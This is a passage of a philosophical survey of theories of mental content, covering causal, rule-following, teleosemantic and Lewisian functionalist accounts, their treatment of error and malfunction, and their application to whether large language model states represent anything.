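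Fred Dretske's learning period has a similar weakness. Suppose a girl sees only horses while she learns the concept, then mistakes a cow for a horse the evening after her last lesson. She would have made the same judgement if the cow had walked past an evening earlier. Fodor concluded that we could just as well say she had learned a concept that covers both horses and cows. If we answer that her teacher meant her to learn about horses, the theory explains the content of her thoughts by the content of the teacher's. It is also hard to say when learning ends, since children go on misusing words and correcting themselves for years.

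### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. He held that a symbol X means *horse* because cows would stop causing it if horses did, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped, as would happen if someone learned to tell the two apart in the dark. Applying X to a cow is therefore a mistake, and the theory can explain this without appealing to good light or good teaching.

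Fodor's theory gives the right answer here, but it has trouble with causes that bypass perception. A surgeon with an electrode could presumably make the relevant brain cells fire whether or not horses had any effect on them. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that if nearly all brain events can be caused this way, then hardly any symbol has one cause on which all its other causes depend. The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, the two minerals called jade, neither could have lost its power to cause the thought *jade* unless the other lost it too. Each mineral's power depended on the other's, so the theory implies that the thought could not have meant either one.

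The main difficulty is explaining why the dependence holds at all. X is a pattern of activity in some brain cells, and it is strange that a cow's power to produce that pattern should depend on a horse's power to do so. Fodor can't use the obvious explanation, that X means *horse* and cows look like horses in the dark, because he wants to explain meaning by dependence. He could reply that he only needs the dependence to exist and doesn't have to say what produces it. That reply is logically fair, but unless we can find another mechanism, our only reason to believe that the dependence runs from cows to horses seems to be that we already know what X means.

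### Plus and quus

Role theorists can't avoid the problem by replacing causes with inferences, because people are disposed to make bad inferences as well as good ones. If every inference a person would make helps determine her concepts, then someone who answers 115 has correctly performed a different operation, like addition without carrying, rather than made a mistake in addition.

Ned Block asked whether a concept's role consists of what people actually do or of what they would ideally do, and declined to answer because he was "not sure what to say". Boghossian (1989) criticizes him for this in *The Rule-Following Considerations*. Boghossian thinks a role theorist must reject the first option. If role determines meaning, it can't consist of all of a person's actual dispositions, since nothing she was disposed to do would then count as a mistake.

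Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*, which works like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

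If she has meant the other function all along and wants to keep using the word as before, she should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and the sceptic lets her appeal to anything in her past behaviour or her mind. All her earlier answers fit both functions. She may remember a general instruction, such as to count out two heaps and then count them together, but the sceptic can give its words a deviant meaning too. The example is arithmetical, but Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, presents the problem as applying to all linguistic expressions.

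A role theorist will say that the woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her, and that this disposition shows she meant *plus*. Kripke raises three objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out separately.

- **Finitude.** Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic can redefine *quus* so that it differs from *plus* only for those numbers.
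- **Error.** If she is disposed to forget to carry, her dispositions fit addition without carrying better than they fit addition.
- **Normativity.** Her dispositions determine what she will answer. What she means determines what she should answer.

Unlike many philosophers, Boghossian does not treat the objection from normativity as decisive by itself. He suggests that a theorist might find, without appealing to meaning, a property that only a person's correct dispositions have. Her other dispositions could then be dispositions to make mistakes. If the property were also something like the proper working of her mind, it might even explain why she should answer as her correct dispositions lead her to. The force of the objection therefore depends largely on whether anyone can find such a property.

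### Ideal conditions

One way to distinguish correct uses from errors is to count only the dispositions a person would have in ideal conditions as correct. Kripke objected that nobody can know what they would say if their brain were large enough to take in enormous numbers. Fodor replied that nobody knows everything that would be true if there were ideal gases either, yet physicists can still state laws about them.

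Physicists have good reason to trust their idealisation, though, and not every idealisation is legitimate. Boghossian remarks that a tortoise isn't able to overtake a hare merely because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. In 1989 he thought Kripke had to show that the idealisation about adding was illegitimate in this way, but by 2015 he had concluded that it was. A glass could have the same structure on a distant planet as it has here, so it makes sense to say that it is disposed to break there. But a woman who could add any two numbers would need a brain unlike any human being's, perhaps one the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat the world chess champion, but we can't infer from this how good she is at chess now.

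Jared Warren concentrates on errors instead. He proposed in 2020 that a person means addition if, in normal situations, she has a stable disposition to answer with the sum. A situation is normal if nothing such as drink, exhaustion or strange chemicals in the air interferes with her thinking. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of her wrong answers to her right ones approaches zero as she answers more questions. The encyclopedia objects that someone could have this disposition but mean a function like *quus*, so some of her answers would be wrong even though all of them were sums. It argues that Warren could exclude this only by adding that she means addition in normal situations, which would make his theory circular.

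This objection seems too quick, because it assumes that Warren is wrong. If he is right about what meaning addition consists in, nobody could have the disposition and mean *quus*. A better objection is that some rested, sober people make the same mistake every time. A schoolgirl who never carries will answer 115 whenever anyone asks her for 68 + 57. Warren has to say that she doesn't mean addition, but her teacher would say that she does and hasn't learned to do it properly.

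A role theorist could reply that the schoolgirl has other relevant dispositions. If she counted out 68 beans, added 57 more and counted the whole pile, she would withdraw her answer. Perhaps what she means depends on the answers she would keep after checking. This is more promising than appealing to what she would say with a clear head, but people also "correct" right answers to wrong ones, so the theorist must say which changes of mind count as corrections.

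Båve (2019), in *Semantic dispositionalism without exceptions*, notes that people may fail to make the required inference because they are drunk or confused, hold an odd theory, or have something wrong with their neurons. He defines possession of a concept by counterfactuals about what would happen in other circumstances, rather than by what a thinker is disposed to infer. He argues that this handles all these exceptions.

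### Norms of use

On Robert Brandom's normative theory, the schoolgirl's answer is wrong because the rules for "plus" don't permit it, even if she gives it regularly. A naturalist will want to know why she is subject to those rules rather than to the rules for adding without carrying.

In 1980 Crispin Wright proposed that correctness comes from agreement in a community. On this view, the schoolgirl is wrong because her classmates and teachers answer 125. Boghossian objects that members of a community share many dispositions to make mistakes. If one person would take a certain cow for a horse on a dark night, nearly everybody else would too. On Wright's account, they would all be right, and the community's word "horse" would apply to that cow. The community also cannot add numbers that are too long for any of its members to add.

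A supporter of Wright's view might say that people would change their minds in the morning, when they saw the cow properly. But this appeals to better conditions, as Warren does, so the supporter must explain why the community's judgement is better in the morning. Boghossian thinks we can't explain content in more basic terms. Anyone who agrees with him can still distinguish correct inferences from incorrect ones, but has given up on a naturalistic theory.

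### What would make the action succeed

Success semantics, on which a belief is true in the circumstances that would make the resulting actions succeed, has an advantage here. Suppose the woman who takes a cow for a horse wants to ride home. She saddles the animal, but it doesn't carry her home. Her plan depended on its being a horse, not on what she or her neighbours would call it, so her belief can be false even if everyone is disposed to share it.

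The same approach works for much of arithmetic. If 68 adults and 57 children are coming to a wedding, a host who puts out 115 chairs will leave ten people standing, and one who follows the rule for *quus* will leave 120 standing. But this shows only that the host's belief about how many guests are coming is false. The beliefs that 68 + 57 = 125 and that 2 + 2 = 4 are both true in all circumstances, so the theorist can't distinguish them by the circumstances in which an action would succeed. The theorist has to find the contents of beliefs about guests and chairs first, and then work out what "plus" contributes to them.

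Success also can't settle which answer is correct for numbers too large for anyone to use. Looking further back in history doesn't help either, because although our ancestors' calculations may have succeeded because they gave the sum, a suitable version of *quus* would have given the same result for every number they dealt with.

David Lewis thought his preference for natural properties solved this problem. Adding is doing the same thing with numbers of any size, while following the rule for *quus* is doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. So addition is a more eligible meaning. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness applies both to properties like mass and to mathematical functions. Even if one does, it helps less with the schoolgirl, because addition without carrying is also a fairly simple procedure and fits what she does better than addition does.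 To show that she is trying to add, Lewis has to appeal to her checking, her teachers or the failure of her plans.

### Malfunction

History-based theorists can explain malfunction simply, because a part can keep the function it was selected for while failing to perform it. If damage stops someone's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, secreting it is still the gland's function. A theorist who identifies a part's function with what it is now disposed to do can't say this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nothing can then have a function that it lacks the disposition to perform.

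The same account applies to states with content. Suppose an injury crosses some connections in a frog's brain, so that its prey signal still occurs when a fly goes past but now makes the frog duck. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the signal still means that there is food, and it is true because there is a fly. The frog's response is what has gone wrong, so malfunction is different from misrepresentation. Misrepresentation can also occur without any damage, at least for Millikan and David Papineau, as when a healthy frog snaps at a pellet.

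A theorist who looks only at what the signal does in the injured frog might conclude that it now means *danger overhead*, since that is when ducking would help. On this view, the frog's brain works properly but mistakes flies for danger. This isn't absurd, especially if the frog keeps ducking for years. But a vet treating the injury would need to know what the signal was for, and could find out only from the frog's past or from other frogs.

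In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), Lewis appealed to the role a state has in other people. He imagined a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who reacts to injuries much as we do, but whose pain consists in the inflation of cavities in his feet. He thought that both could be in pain, even though the madman's state lacks pain's usual role and the Martian's is physically different from ours.

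Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, sets out Lewis's solution. A state is pain for a population if it has the typical causes and effects of pain in all but a few members. An individual is in pain if he is in a state that is pain for the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his state has those causes and effects in most humans, and the Martian is in pain because his state has them in most Martians.

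In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis extended this to belief and desire, as in his example of the faulty calculator. He presented it as a compromise between two intuitions. The first is that a mental state could occasionally fail to play its usual role. The second is that whether Karl is in pain, or believes that he is a fool, shouldn't depend on what happens inside anybody else. Lewis respected the first only for exceptional cases, since most members of the population must be normal. He gave up part of the second, because the content of a state inside Karl can depend partly on other people.

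The drawback of this is clearest if the injury becomes normal. Suppose a virus crosses the same connections in nearly every frog. If the population consists of the frogs now alive, the prey signal changes meaning in the few healthy ones, although nothing has happened to them. Lewis could include frogs from other times, and he did want to count some merely possible members of a kind. On a history-based theory, however, the virus makes no immediate difference to what the signal means, even though the signal now rarely has its old effect.

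*Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more general problem for Lewis. If a state counts as pain because of what is typical in a population, the paper argues, then we can interpret any single member as being in pain or in pleasure, or as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. For example, we can define a state that everyone except Ann is in when their pain fibres are active, and that Ann is in when she is hungry. In nearly everyone, this state has the causes and effects of pain, so it counts as pain for the population, and Ann is in pain whenever she is hungry. The paper doesn't offer its argument as a reason to reject Lewis's kind of functionalism, and Lewis can exclude gerrymandered states by his preference for natural properties. But then a typical role is not enough to determine what state Ann is in.

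### Does the choice of population bring back history?

Lewis gave four considerations for choosing the appropriate population. It should preferably be humanity, the individual should belong to it, he should not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind. Alward counts how many of these each candidate population satisfies. For the human madman, humanity satisfies three, and the group of people wired like him satisfies only two. For a mad Martian, three populations tie at two each, although Lewis wanted Martians to be the appropriate population. Humanity is human and a natural kind, Martians are a natural kind to which he belongs, and mad Martians are a group to which he belongs and in which he is not exceptional.

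Alward considers giving less weight to being human and to being unexceptional, but then has to decide which matters more. For an intelligent robot, the right population is presumably robots of the same design, which are not a natural kind, so being unexceptional should matter more than being human. For the madman, being human should matter more, in case his odd reactions are normal in some wider group of animals. Alward concludes that the view may be beyond saving. Lewis admitted that his criteria would not settle every hard case and accepted that a person's attitudes are indeterminate when different choices of population give different results. That seems reasonable for the mad Martian but is harder to accept for someone who has had a stroke.

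None of the four considerations involves the past. But biologists usually group animals into species at least partly by descent. If the madman is human because his parents were, what he feels depends on his ancestry. Lewis could instead try to define the population by present likeness. A stroke leaves most of a person's brain and body as they were, so she still resembles other people far more than she resembles anything else. Swampman would count as human for the same reason.

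Classifying a thing by its present likeness to others fails when damage makes it resemble a healthy member of another kind. Suppose a factory makes two models of calculator from the same parts. A certain hardware state stores a number in the first model and signals a low battery in the second. A fault on the first model's production line then produces a machine exactly like the second model. If we go by likeness, this machine is a working calculator of the second model, and the state means that its battery is low. To call it a faulty calculator of the first model, we have to mention where it came from.

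Lewis must therefore either define populations by present facts, and accept that some apparent malfunctions aren't malfunctions, or define them partly by descent. The second option wouldn't commit him to teleosemantics, because the role a state typically plays in the population would still determine its content, whether or not selection ever favoured the state for playing that role.

### Flies and pellets in three places

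The theories are easiest to compare on a single hypothetical case. In the wild, 95 of every 100 snaps a frog makes are at flies and 5 are at inedible pellets. In one laboratory the proportions are reversed. A second laboratory has the same proportions as the first, but its pellets are nutritious. In all three places the pellets are small, dark and moving through the air, and the frog can't tell them from flies. The frog grew up in the wild, comes from a long line of wild frogs, and has only just arrived in each laboratory.

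| Theory | Content of the signal | Errors in the wild | Errors with inedible pellets | Errors with nutritious pellets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Fly or pellet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Most frequent cause | Fly in the wild, pellet in both laboratories | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving thing, at best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving thing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Millikan | Food | 5 | 95 | 0 |
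| Papineau | Flying insect | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| Shea | Nutritious flying object | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Functions as present benefits | Food | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Success semantics or Lewis, if frogs want food | Food | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Short-armed role alone | Neither true nor false until we add a theory of reference | – | – | – |
| Inferential role | None, if frogs make no inferences | – | – | – |

A natural improvement on the crude causal theory, given in the row for the most frequent cause, is to let the signal mean whichever of the two things usually triggers it. But it is hard to believe that carrying a frog from its pond to the first laboratory changes its signal's meaning from *fly* to *pellet*. The frog's only errors in the laboratory would then be its snaps at flies, even though those are the only snaps that feed it. Papineau's example of monkeys whose alarm calls are mostly false also suggests that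 frequency is the wrong thing to measure.

Fodor's row needs the words "at best". Flies and pellets are like jadeite and nephrite, since no change in the frog could stop one from causing the signal without also stopping the other. But if flies became large and pale, they would no longer set off the signal, while small dark things still would, which suggests that the signal means *small, dark, moving thing*. By the same reasoning, the theory may imply that the signal means a pattern on the retina, because if small dark things came to cast a different pattern, they would no longer set off the signal, while the old pattern still would.

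On Karen Neander's theory, a frog that starves among inedible pellets has represented everything correctly. She can attribute the starvation to its surroundings rather than its eyesight. Millikan and Papineau both count 95 of its snaps as errors, and they disagree only when the pellets are nutritious. Millikan then counts the snaps as correct because the pellets are food. Papineau still counts the 95 snaps as errors, even though they feed the frog, because he takes the system's job to be catching insects. These errors are odd, since correcting them would leave the frog hungry. Success semantics gives Millikan's answer if the frog wants food, and Papineau's if it wants insects.

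The past makes no difference to most of these results. Millikan's and Shea's theories rely on history, while success semantics and the view that functions are present benefits do not, yet all four give 5, 95 and 0. They agree because each ties content to the condition in which snapping benefits the frog, and that condition is the same for this frog as it was for its ancestors. They would disagree about a frog assembled by lightning, since on Millikan's theory its signal would mean nothing. They would also disagree about the frog that ducks, if we look only at what its signal does now.

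Millikan and Papineau would disagree further about laboratory frogs that lived on nutritious pellets for thousands of generations and never saw a fly. Pellets would have kept the snapping mechanism in existence, so Papineau would presumably have to say that its function had become to catch pellets, or small nutritious things in general, and that the frogs' snaps at pellets were no longer mistakes. He could not say in which generation this happened. On Millikan's theory, the signal would have meant food all along. If the pellets were inedible, neither of them would have any reason to revise the signal's content. If the frogs survived, it would be because of the five flies they caught in every 100 snaps, and the other 95 snaps would still be errors.

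## What the theories say about artificial systems

Engineers can copy an artificial system exactly, inspect all its internal states and keep a complete record of how it came to have them. They can therefore easily make duplicates like those philosophers had to imagine for Davidson and Oscar. Most recent discussion concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes how a large language model estimates which piece of text will come next. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through many layers of calculation. In each layer, a step called self-attention changes a token's vector based on the tokens before it, so "bat" ends up with a different vector after a sentence about cricket than after one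 about caves. From the final vector, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program picks a fairly probable one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The calculations depend on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by having people rate its answers and adjusting the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations, which include the vectors, change with every input. Goldstein and Levinstein take the activations to be the states that might represent things.

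### Roles without reference

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies inferential role theory to these models. Its main example is the concept of a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, make them bigger than a house for very large parcels, or keep track of them entirely online. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that referents don't determine the concept, because nobody has considered everything that could be a stamp. A stamp is roughly what people pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered, and on this theory the concept consists of its connections with payment, letters and delivery. A model that assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters to get them delivered has acquired part of that role.

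The example counts against the idea that a concept is a list of the things it applies to, but rival theorists needn't accept that idea. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" applied to lakes he had never thought about, because they contained the same liquid as his glass. A current-cause or history-based theorist can similarly explain how a few encounters with stamps, or with talk of stamps, give someone a concept that covers glass stamps.

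Piantadosi and Hill have a stronger case that a model could learn such roles from text. People's concepts shaped the text, so a learner may be able to work back from the text to the concepts, much as astronomers worked out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. The text contains far less than the thinking behind it, but mathematicians have shown that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of only one dimension. Piantadosi and Hill also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never saw a zinc ion in training, yet it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one would sit.

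According to functional role theories, finding out what a model's states mean requires examining how those states relate to one another. Their meaning can't be read off from the model's training data, architecture or objective (the quantity that training improves). A critic who points out that a model only learned to predict the next word has described its objective, but not the internal organisation that developed to meet it.

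This conclusion combines a claim about evidence with a claim about what content is. Almost anyone could accept that a model's objective is poor evidence of its internal organisation. But Piantadosi and Hill also hold that this organisation gives the states their meaning, which history-based theorists deny. On a theory like Millikan's or Shea's, two models with different histories could represent different things, or one could represent nothing, even if their states relate to one another in the same way. The training objective is then one of the first things to look at, because it helps determine which functions the states acquired.

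### The octopus

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to connect words with things is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) retells it. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them. Its answers seem sensible, and some contain the word "coconut", but the octopus has no way of connecting that word with coconuts. Its skill with messages wouldn't help it pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. A model that has only received text seems to be in the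 same position.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only part of the concept's role, such as what coconuts look like. People had a concept of water before they knew it was H₂O. The comparison is not very close, because those people could pick out water without knowing its composition, such as by drinking it. The octopus can't pick out anything on the islands, so nothing seems to prevent the kind of swap Putnam described, in which every word changes its referent but the pattern of messages stays the same.

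Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that connections between a model's states could form indefinitely many coherent networks, and that something outside these networks has to explain why one of them fits our world. They therefore think the real question is about referential grounding, which connects a state to things in the world, rather than relational grounding, which connects it only to other states. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the question but argues that it is still unanswered.

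A long-armed role theorist has a better reply to Bender and Koller. Harman extended the role of "elm" into the minds of experts, and the octopus's state for "coconut" is likewise connected to coconuts through the islanders, who see and eat them. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text causes activations in a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it.

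Williams doubts that such indirect links are good enough, since people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long past. The word "dragon" appears in a great deal of text, and no dragon caused any of it. Someone who has only heard of uranium also differs from the octopus, because she can think of uranium as a heavy metal that people dig out of the ground, and she has handled metal and seen the ground. Even the octopus knows what it is to eat, so it could guess that a coconut is a kind of food. Goldstein and Levinstein think that a sufficiently capable octopus could form such hypotheses, as scientists do about things too small to see, though they are unsure whether it represents anything on the islands. A model that has only received text has no experience of food or metal on which to base such guesses.

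Coelho Mollo and Millière respond with a thought experiment. Suppose that devices in millions of people's brains record everything they see, hear and do over a lifetime, and that a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network's states for words would be richly connected to its states for sights, sounds and movements. But it too would never have touched anything, since it would only have received records of other people's contact with the world. On their view, it would have more information than a language model but no more direct access to things. This seems right, and it makes the octopus example less decisive, because if a lack of direct contact rules out content, it also rules out content in a network trained on millions of lifetimes of human experience.

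### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even the right inferential roles would not be enough for meaning. Suppose someone says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Whether her sentence is about a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends to say. They think the same is true of language in general, because any sounds or marks could have had countless different meanings. A language model has no such intentions, so its outputs mean nothing, although readers naturally interpret them. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out the sentence about the bat, it wouldn't mean anything either.

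Their reasons for denying intentions to models are less convincing than their account of why speakers need them. They say, for example, that a model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. But this is true only of the token's initial vector. Self-attention then changes that vector, and the result can depend on whether the conversation has been about mammals or cricket. They also point out that the same kind of network could process images or the brain activity of a fish, and that nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for language. But nerve cells in the eye and the ear send much the same kind of pulses, and nobody concludes from this that the pulses can't carry different contents.

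Hattiangadi and Schoubye then consider logical words, for which role theories work best. A model might reliably go from P and Q to "P and Q", and from "P and Q" to each of them. They grant, for the sake of argument, that following this pattern is enough for a person to mean conjunction by "and". But an electrical switch whose output is high only when both inputs are high can follow the same pattern, and it isn't thinking about conjunction. They conclude that a model's "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false, and they deny that these sentences do.

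Their point can be made sharper, because the pattern doesn't even determine which logical word the switch embodies. The switch computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if high voltage stands for "false", since its output is low whenever at least one input is low. A role theorist can reply that accepting a thought is not just the mirror image of rejecting it, since a person acts on what she accepts. That distinguishes the two readings for a person, but it is harder to say what acting on a sentence would be for a model whose only behaviour is to produce more sentences. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic, and think that relations between states may be enough to give a model meaningful logical words, whatever is true of its other words.

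Another defence of the claim that a model's outputs have meaning appeals to the history of the words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine that Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when in fact Gödel did. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can get its words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must intend to use the name as others do. If she decided to call her pet aardvark "Peano", her use of the name would no longer refer to the mathematician.

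The dispute over whether a model's sentences mean anything has limited bearing on whether its internal states represent anything. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, someone who reads French aloud without understanding it has plenty of thoughts, whether or not her spoken sentences have meaning. Likewise, a model could produce meaningless sentences and still have states that represent something, or produce meaningful sentences without having such states.

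In his 2025 map of the positions, Anders Søgaard asks whether a writer credits the pre-trained model with meaning or only a chatbot that has learned from human feedback, whether that meaning consists in inference or in reference, and whether reference depends on causes inside or outside the system. Piantadosi and Hill defend meaning through inference, while Coelho Mollo and Millière focus mainly on reference and think human feedback is the best place to look for it.

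### What training selects for

On a history-based theory, what a network's states refer to depends on which functions, if any, training gives them. Goldstein and Levinstein think that gradient descent is enough like natural selection to give them functions. Weights that reduce errors tend to persist, as do traits that help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces errors. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

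A more important difference is that natural selection needs a population of competing variants, and pre-training usually changes a single network. Gradient descent is more like how a rat learns to press a lever. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and say that learning can be enough for content without selection. Shea and most other teleosemanticists would agree. But for a theorist who requires natural selection, no amount of training would give a network content. The same seems to follow from Neander's reply to Lalor, since Neander held that learning depends on perceptual states whose functions come from evolution.

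If training does provide functions, they could concern either text or the world. Suppose that "the capital of Australia is" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed 60 times by "Canberra" and 40 times by "Sydney". Pre-training penalises a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average penalty |
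|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The model in the second row assigns nearly all its probability to the right answer, but gradient descent would change its weights until it assigned more to "Sydney". Pre-training rewards it for matching what people write, including their mistakes.

Williams reaches the same conclusion using an example about a different capital. He applies Shea's theory, on which success is whatever past processes stabilised, to "text-bound" models, which have contact only with text. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that kept answering "Warsaw" would be failing at the task of naming the capital but still doing well at the task of predicting what people write. Williams thinks that a model with only pre-training has the task of prediction. A model that has also learned from human feedback can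 have the task of giving true answers, because raters mark down false answers for being false.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the same change by distinguishing a model's proximate function, which is always to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting tokens. Rating a model's answers for truthfulness gives it the ultimate function of producing true ones, so a false answer fails by a standard outside language. They suggest more tentatively that a model could acquire such functions without human feedback. The examples in a user's prompt might set a temporary standard of truth, or predicting a board game's notation might require learning which moves are legal.

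Both papers face the difficulty that raters reward answers they believe, whether or not those answers are true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, raters who hadn't heard the news would still reward "Warsaw". So it seems at least as accurate to say that feedback trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The frog's case is different, because a fly fed the frog whether or not anyone thought it was food. Williams could reply that approval depends partly on the facts, since raters can look things up, and that they would eventually reward "Kraków". That is plausible for capital cities, but less so for subjects on which all the raters are mistaken.

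Even if a model's only task is to predict text, its parts may have other functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. A model that has to continue a physics textbook would do better if it represented some physics. Williams accepts that this is possible. In his example, a model continuing an essay by someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. But it might also rely only on which words tend to occur together, and he thinks a pre-trained model's task doesn't settle which it does.

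Under Shea's test for choosing between contents, whether a state in a pre-trained model represents words or the world depends partly on how widely the model uses it. Suppose a state links Poland with Warsaw. When the model predicts sentences about capitals, the test seems to favour words. The state's match with what people write explains the good predictions directly, while its match with the real capital explains them only if we add that people usually write the truth about capitals. But the same state may also help the model to continue sentences about embassies, railway timetables and the signing of treaties. These sentences may share no single pattern of words, and the simplest explanation of why one state helps with all of them may be that Warsaw is the capital. Papineau appealed to the same consideration in discussing the kimu.

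### Images and tools

The octopus had only a cable, but many current models also receive images and act through other programs. In a Brains Blog post revisiting their 2023 argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have since come to handle more kinds of input, and that developers more often build them into systems that use tools. Goldstein and Levinstein describe models that process pictures and words together, so that a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" produce related vectors. They also describe coding agents, which break a large task into parts, write programs, run tests and try again when a test fails. Even if the octopus example shows that text-only models represent nothing outside language, they say, this would matter little now that many models aren't limited to text.

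How much these changes matter depends on the theory. They matter immediately on long-armed role theories and current-cause theories, because a photograph of a coconut can now activate the state that goes with "coconut", and a coding agent's state can lead to changes in a real file. These connections can help rule out swapped referents.

For history-based theorists, a camera or a robot arm adds nothing to what a system represents unless it affects what the system learns. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a network that learned to match images with their captions. Its training rewarded correct pairings, and they think this gives it no function that concerns the things in the pictures. They also discuss SayCan, in which a language model breaks down a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot fetches apples, but nobody trained the language model on whether it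 succeeded, so the apples contribute nothing to the functions of the model's states. By contrast, in an experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, an agent in a virtual room saw unfamiliar objects, was told their names, and was then rewarded for picking up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's states refer to the virtual objects.

The same reasoning applies to coding agents. If developers train an agent on whether its programs pass tests, its states can acquire functions that concern what the programs do. This would also avoid the difficulty about human raters, because a program passes or fails regardless of what anyone believes about it. If the agent uses tests only after training, the history-based theorist has no such reason to attribute new contents to its states, unless adapting within a single session counts as learning.

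Success semantics requires desires as well as actions. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models probably have representations, but that it is still an open question whether they have beliefs and desires. It seems natural to say that a coding agent believes a certain file contains an error and wants to correct it, but they hesitate because users set its goals, many agents keep no memory from one session to the next, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Whyte's account of basic desires raises a further problem. He holds that satisfying a basic desire makes someone more likely to repeat what she did. If an agent's weights never change and it remembers nothing, success can't make it more likely to repeat what it did.

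### How much is enough

Goldstein and Levinstein's case for representations doesn't rely on any single theory. They take five conditions from the philosophical literature:

- The system's states carry information about the world.
- The states cause its behaviour.
- They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Relations between the states match relations between the things they represent.
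- The states came from a process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein use experiments on networks to argue that language models meet all five conditions. Checking all five is sensible when nobody knows which theory is true, but it supports a fairly weak conclusion. Theories that agree that a state represents something may disagree about what it represents, as they do about the frog. A state in a pre-trained model might carry information about Warsaw, while training selected it for tracking the word "Warsaw". It would then meet each condition, but the theories wouldn't all agree on what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein also say that matching relations don't settle what a state refers to.

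They also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a much higher degree. David Chalmers is more generous. In his 2025 paper on interpreting artificial systems, he proposes looking for generalised attitudes, which play the same part as beliefs and desires but need not share all the other features of human beliefs and desires. Even a thermostat may have them. One could say it registers that the room is at 17 degrees and has the goal that the room be at 20. The proposal lets researchers ask what a model's states are about without first settling whether it really believes anything.

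An obvious objection is that saying a language model has attitudes tells us little if even a thermostat has them. Role theorists had used the thermostat as an example of something that lacks even the concept of heat. Chalmers could answer that the interesting differences lie in how many attitudes a system has and how it combines them. An engineer loses nothing by describing a thermostat as a metal strip that bends, but describing a language model by its weights would take billions of numbers and explain very little.

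This is a good reason to use the looser notion in research, but we can't use that notion to determine when an attitude is mistaken. Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat heats its strip. The thermostat's state may now misrepresent the room's temperature, or correctly represent the strip's. To decide which, we still need a theory of what fixes content, and the theories disagree about artificial systems for the same reasons as before.

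### Four networks with one organisation

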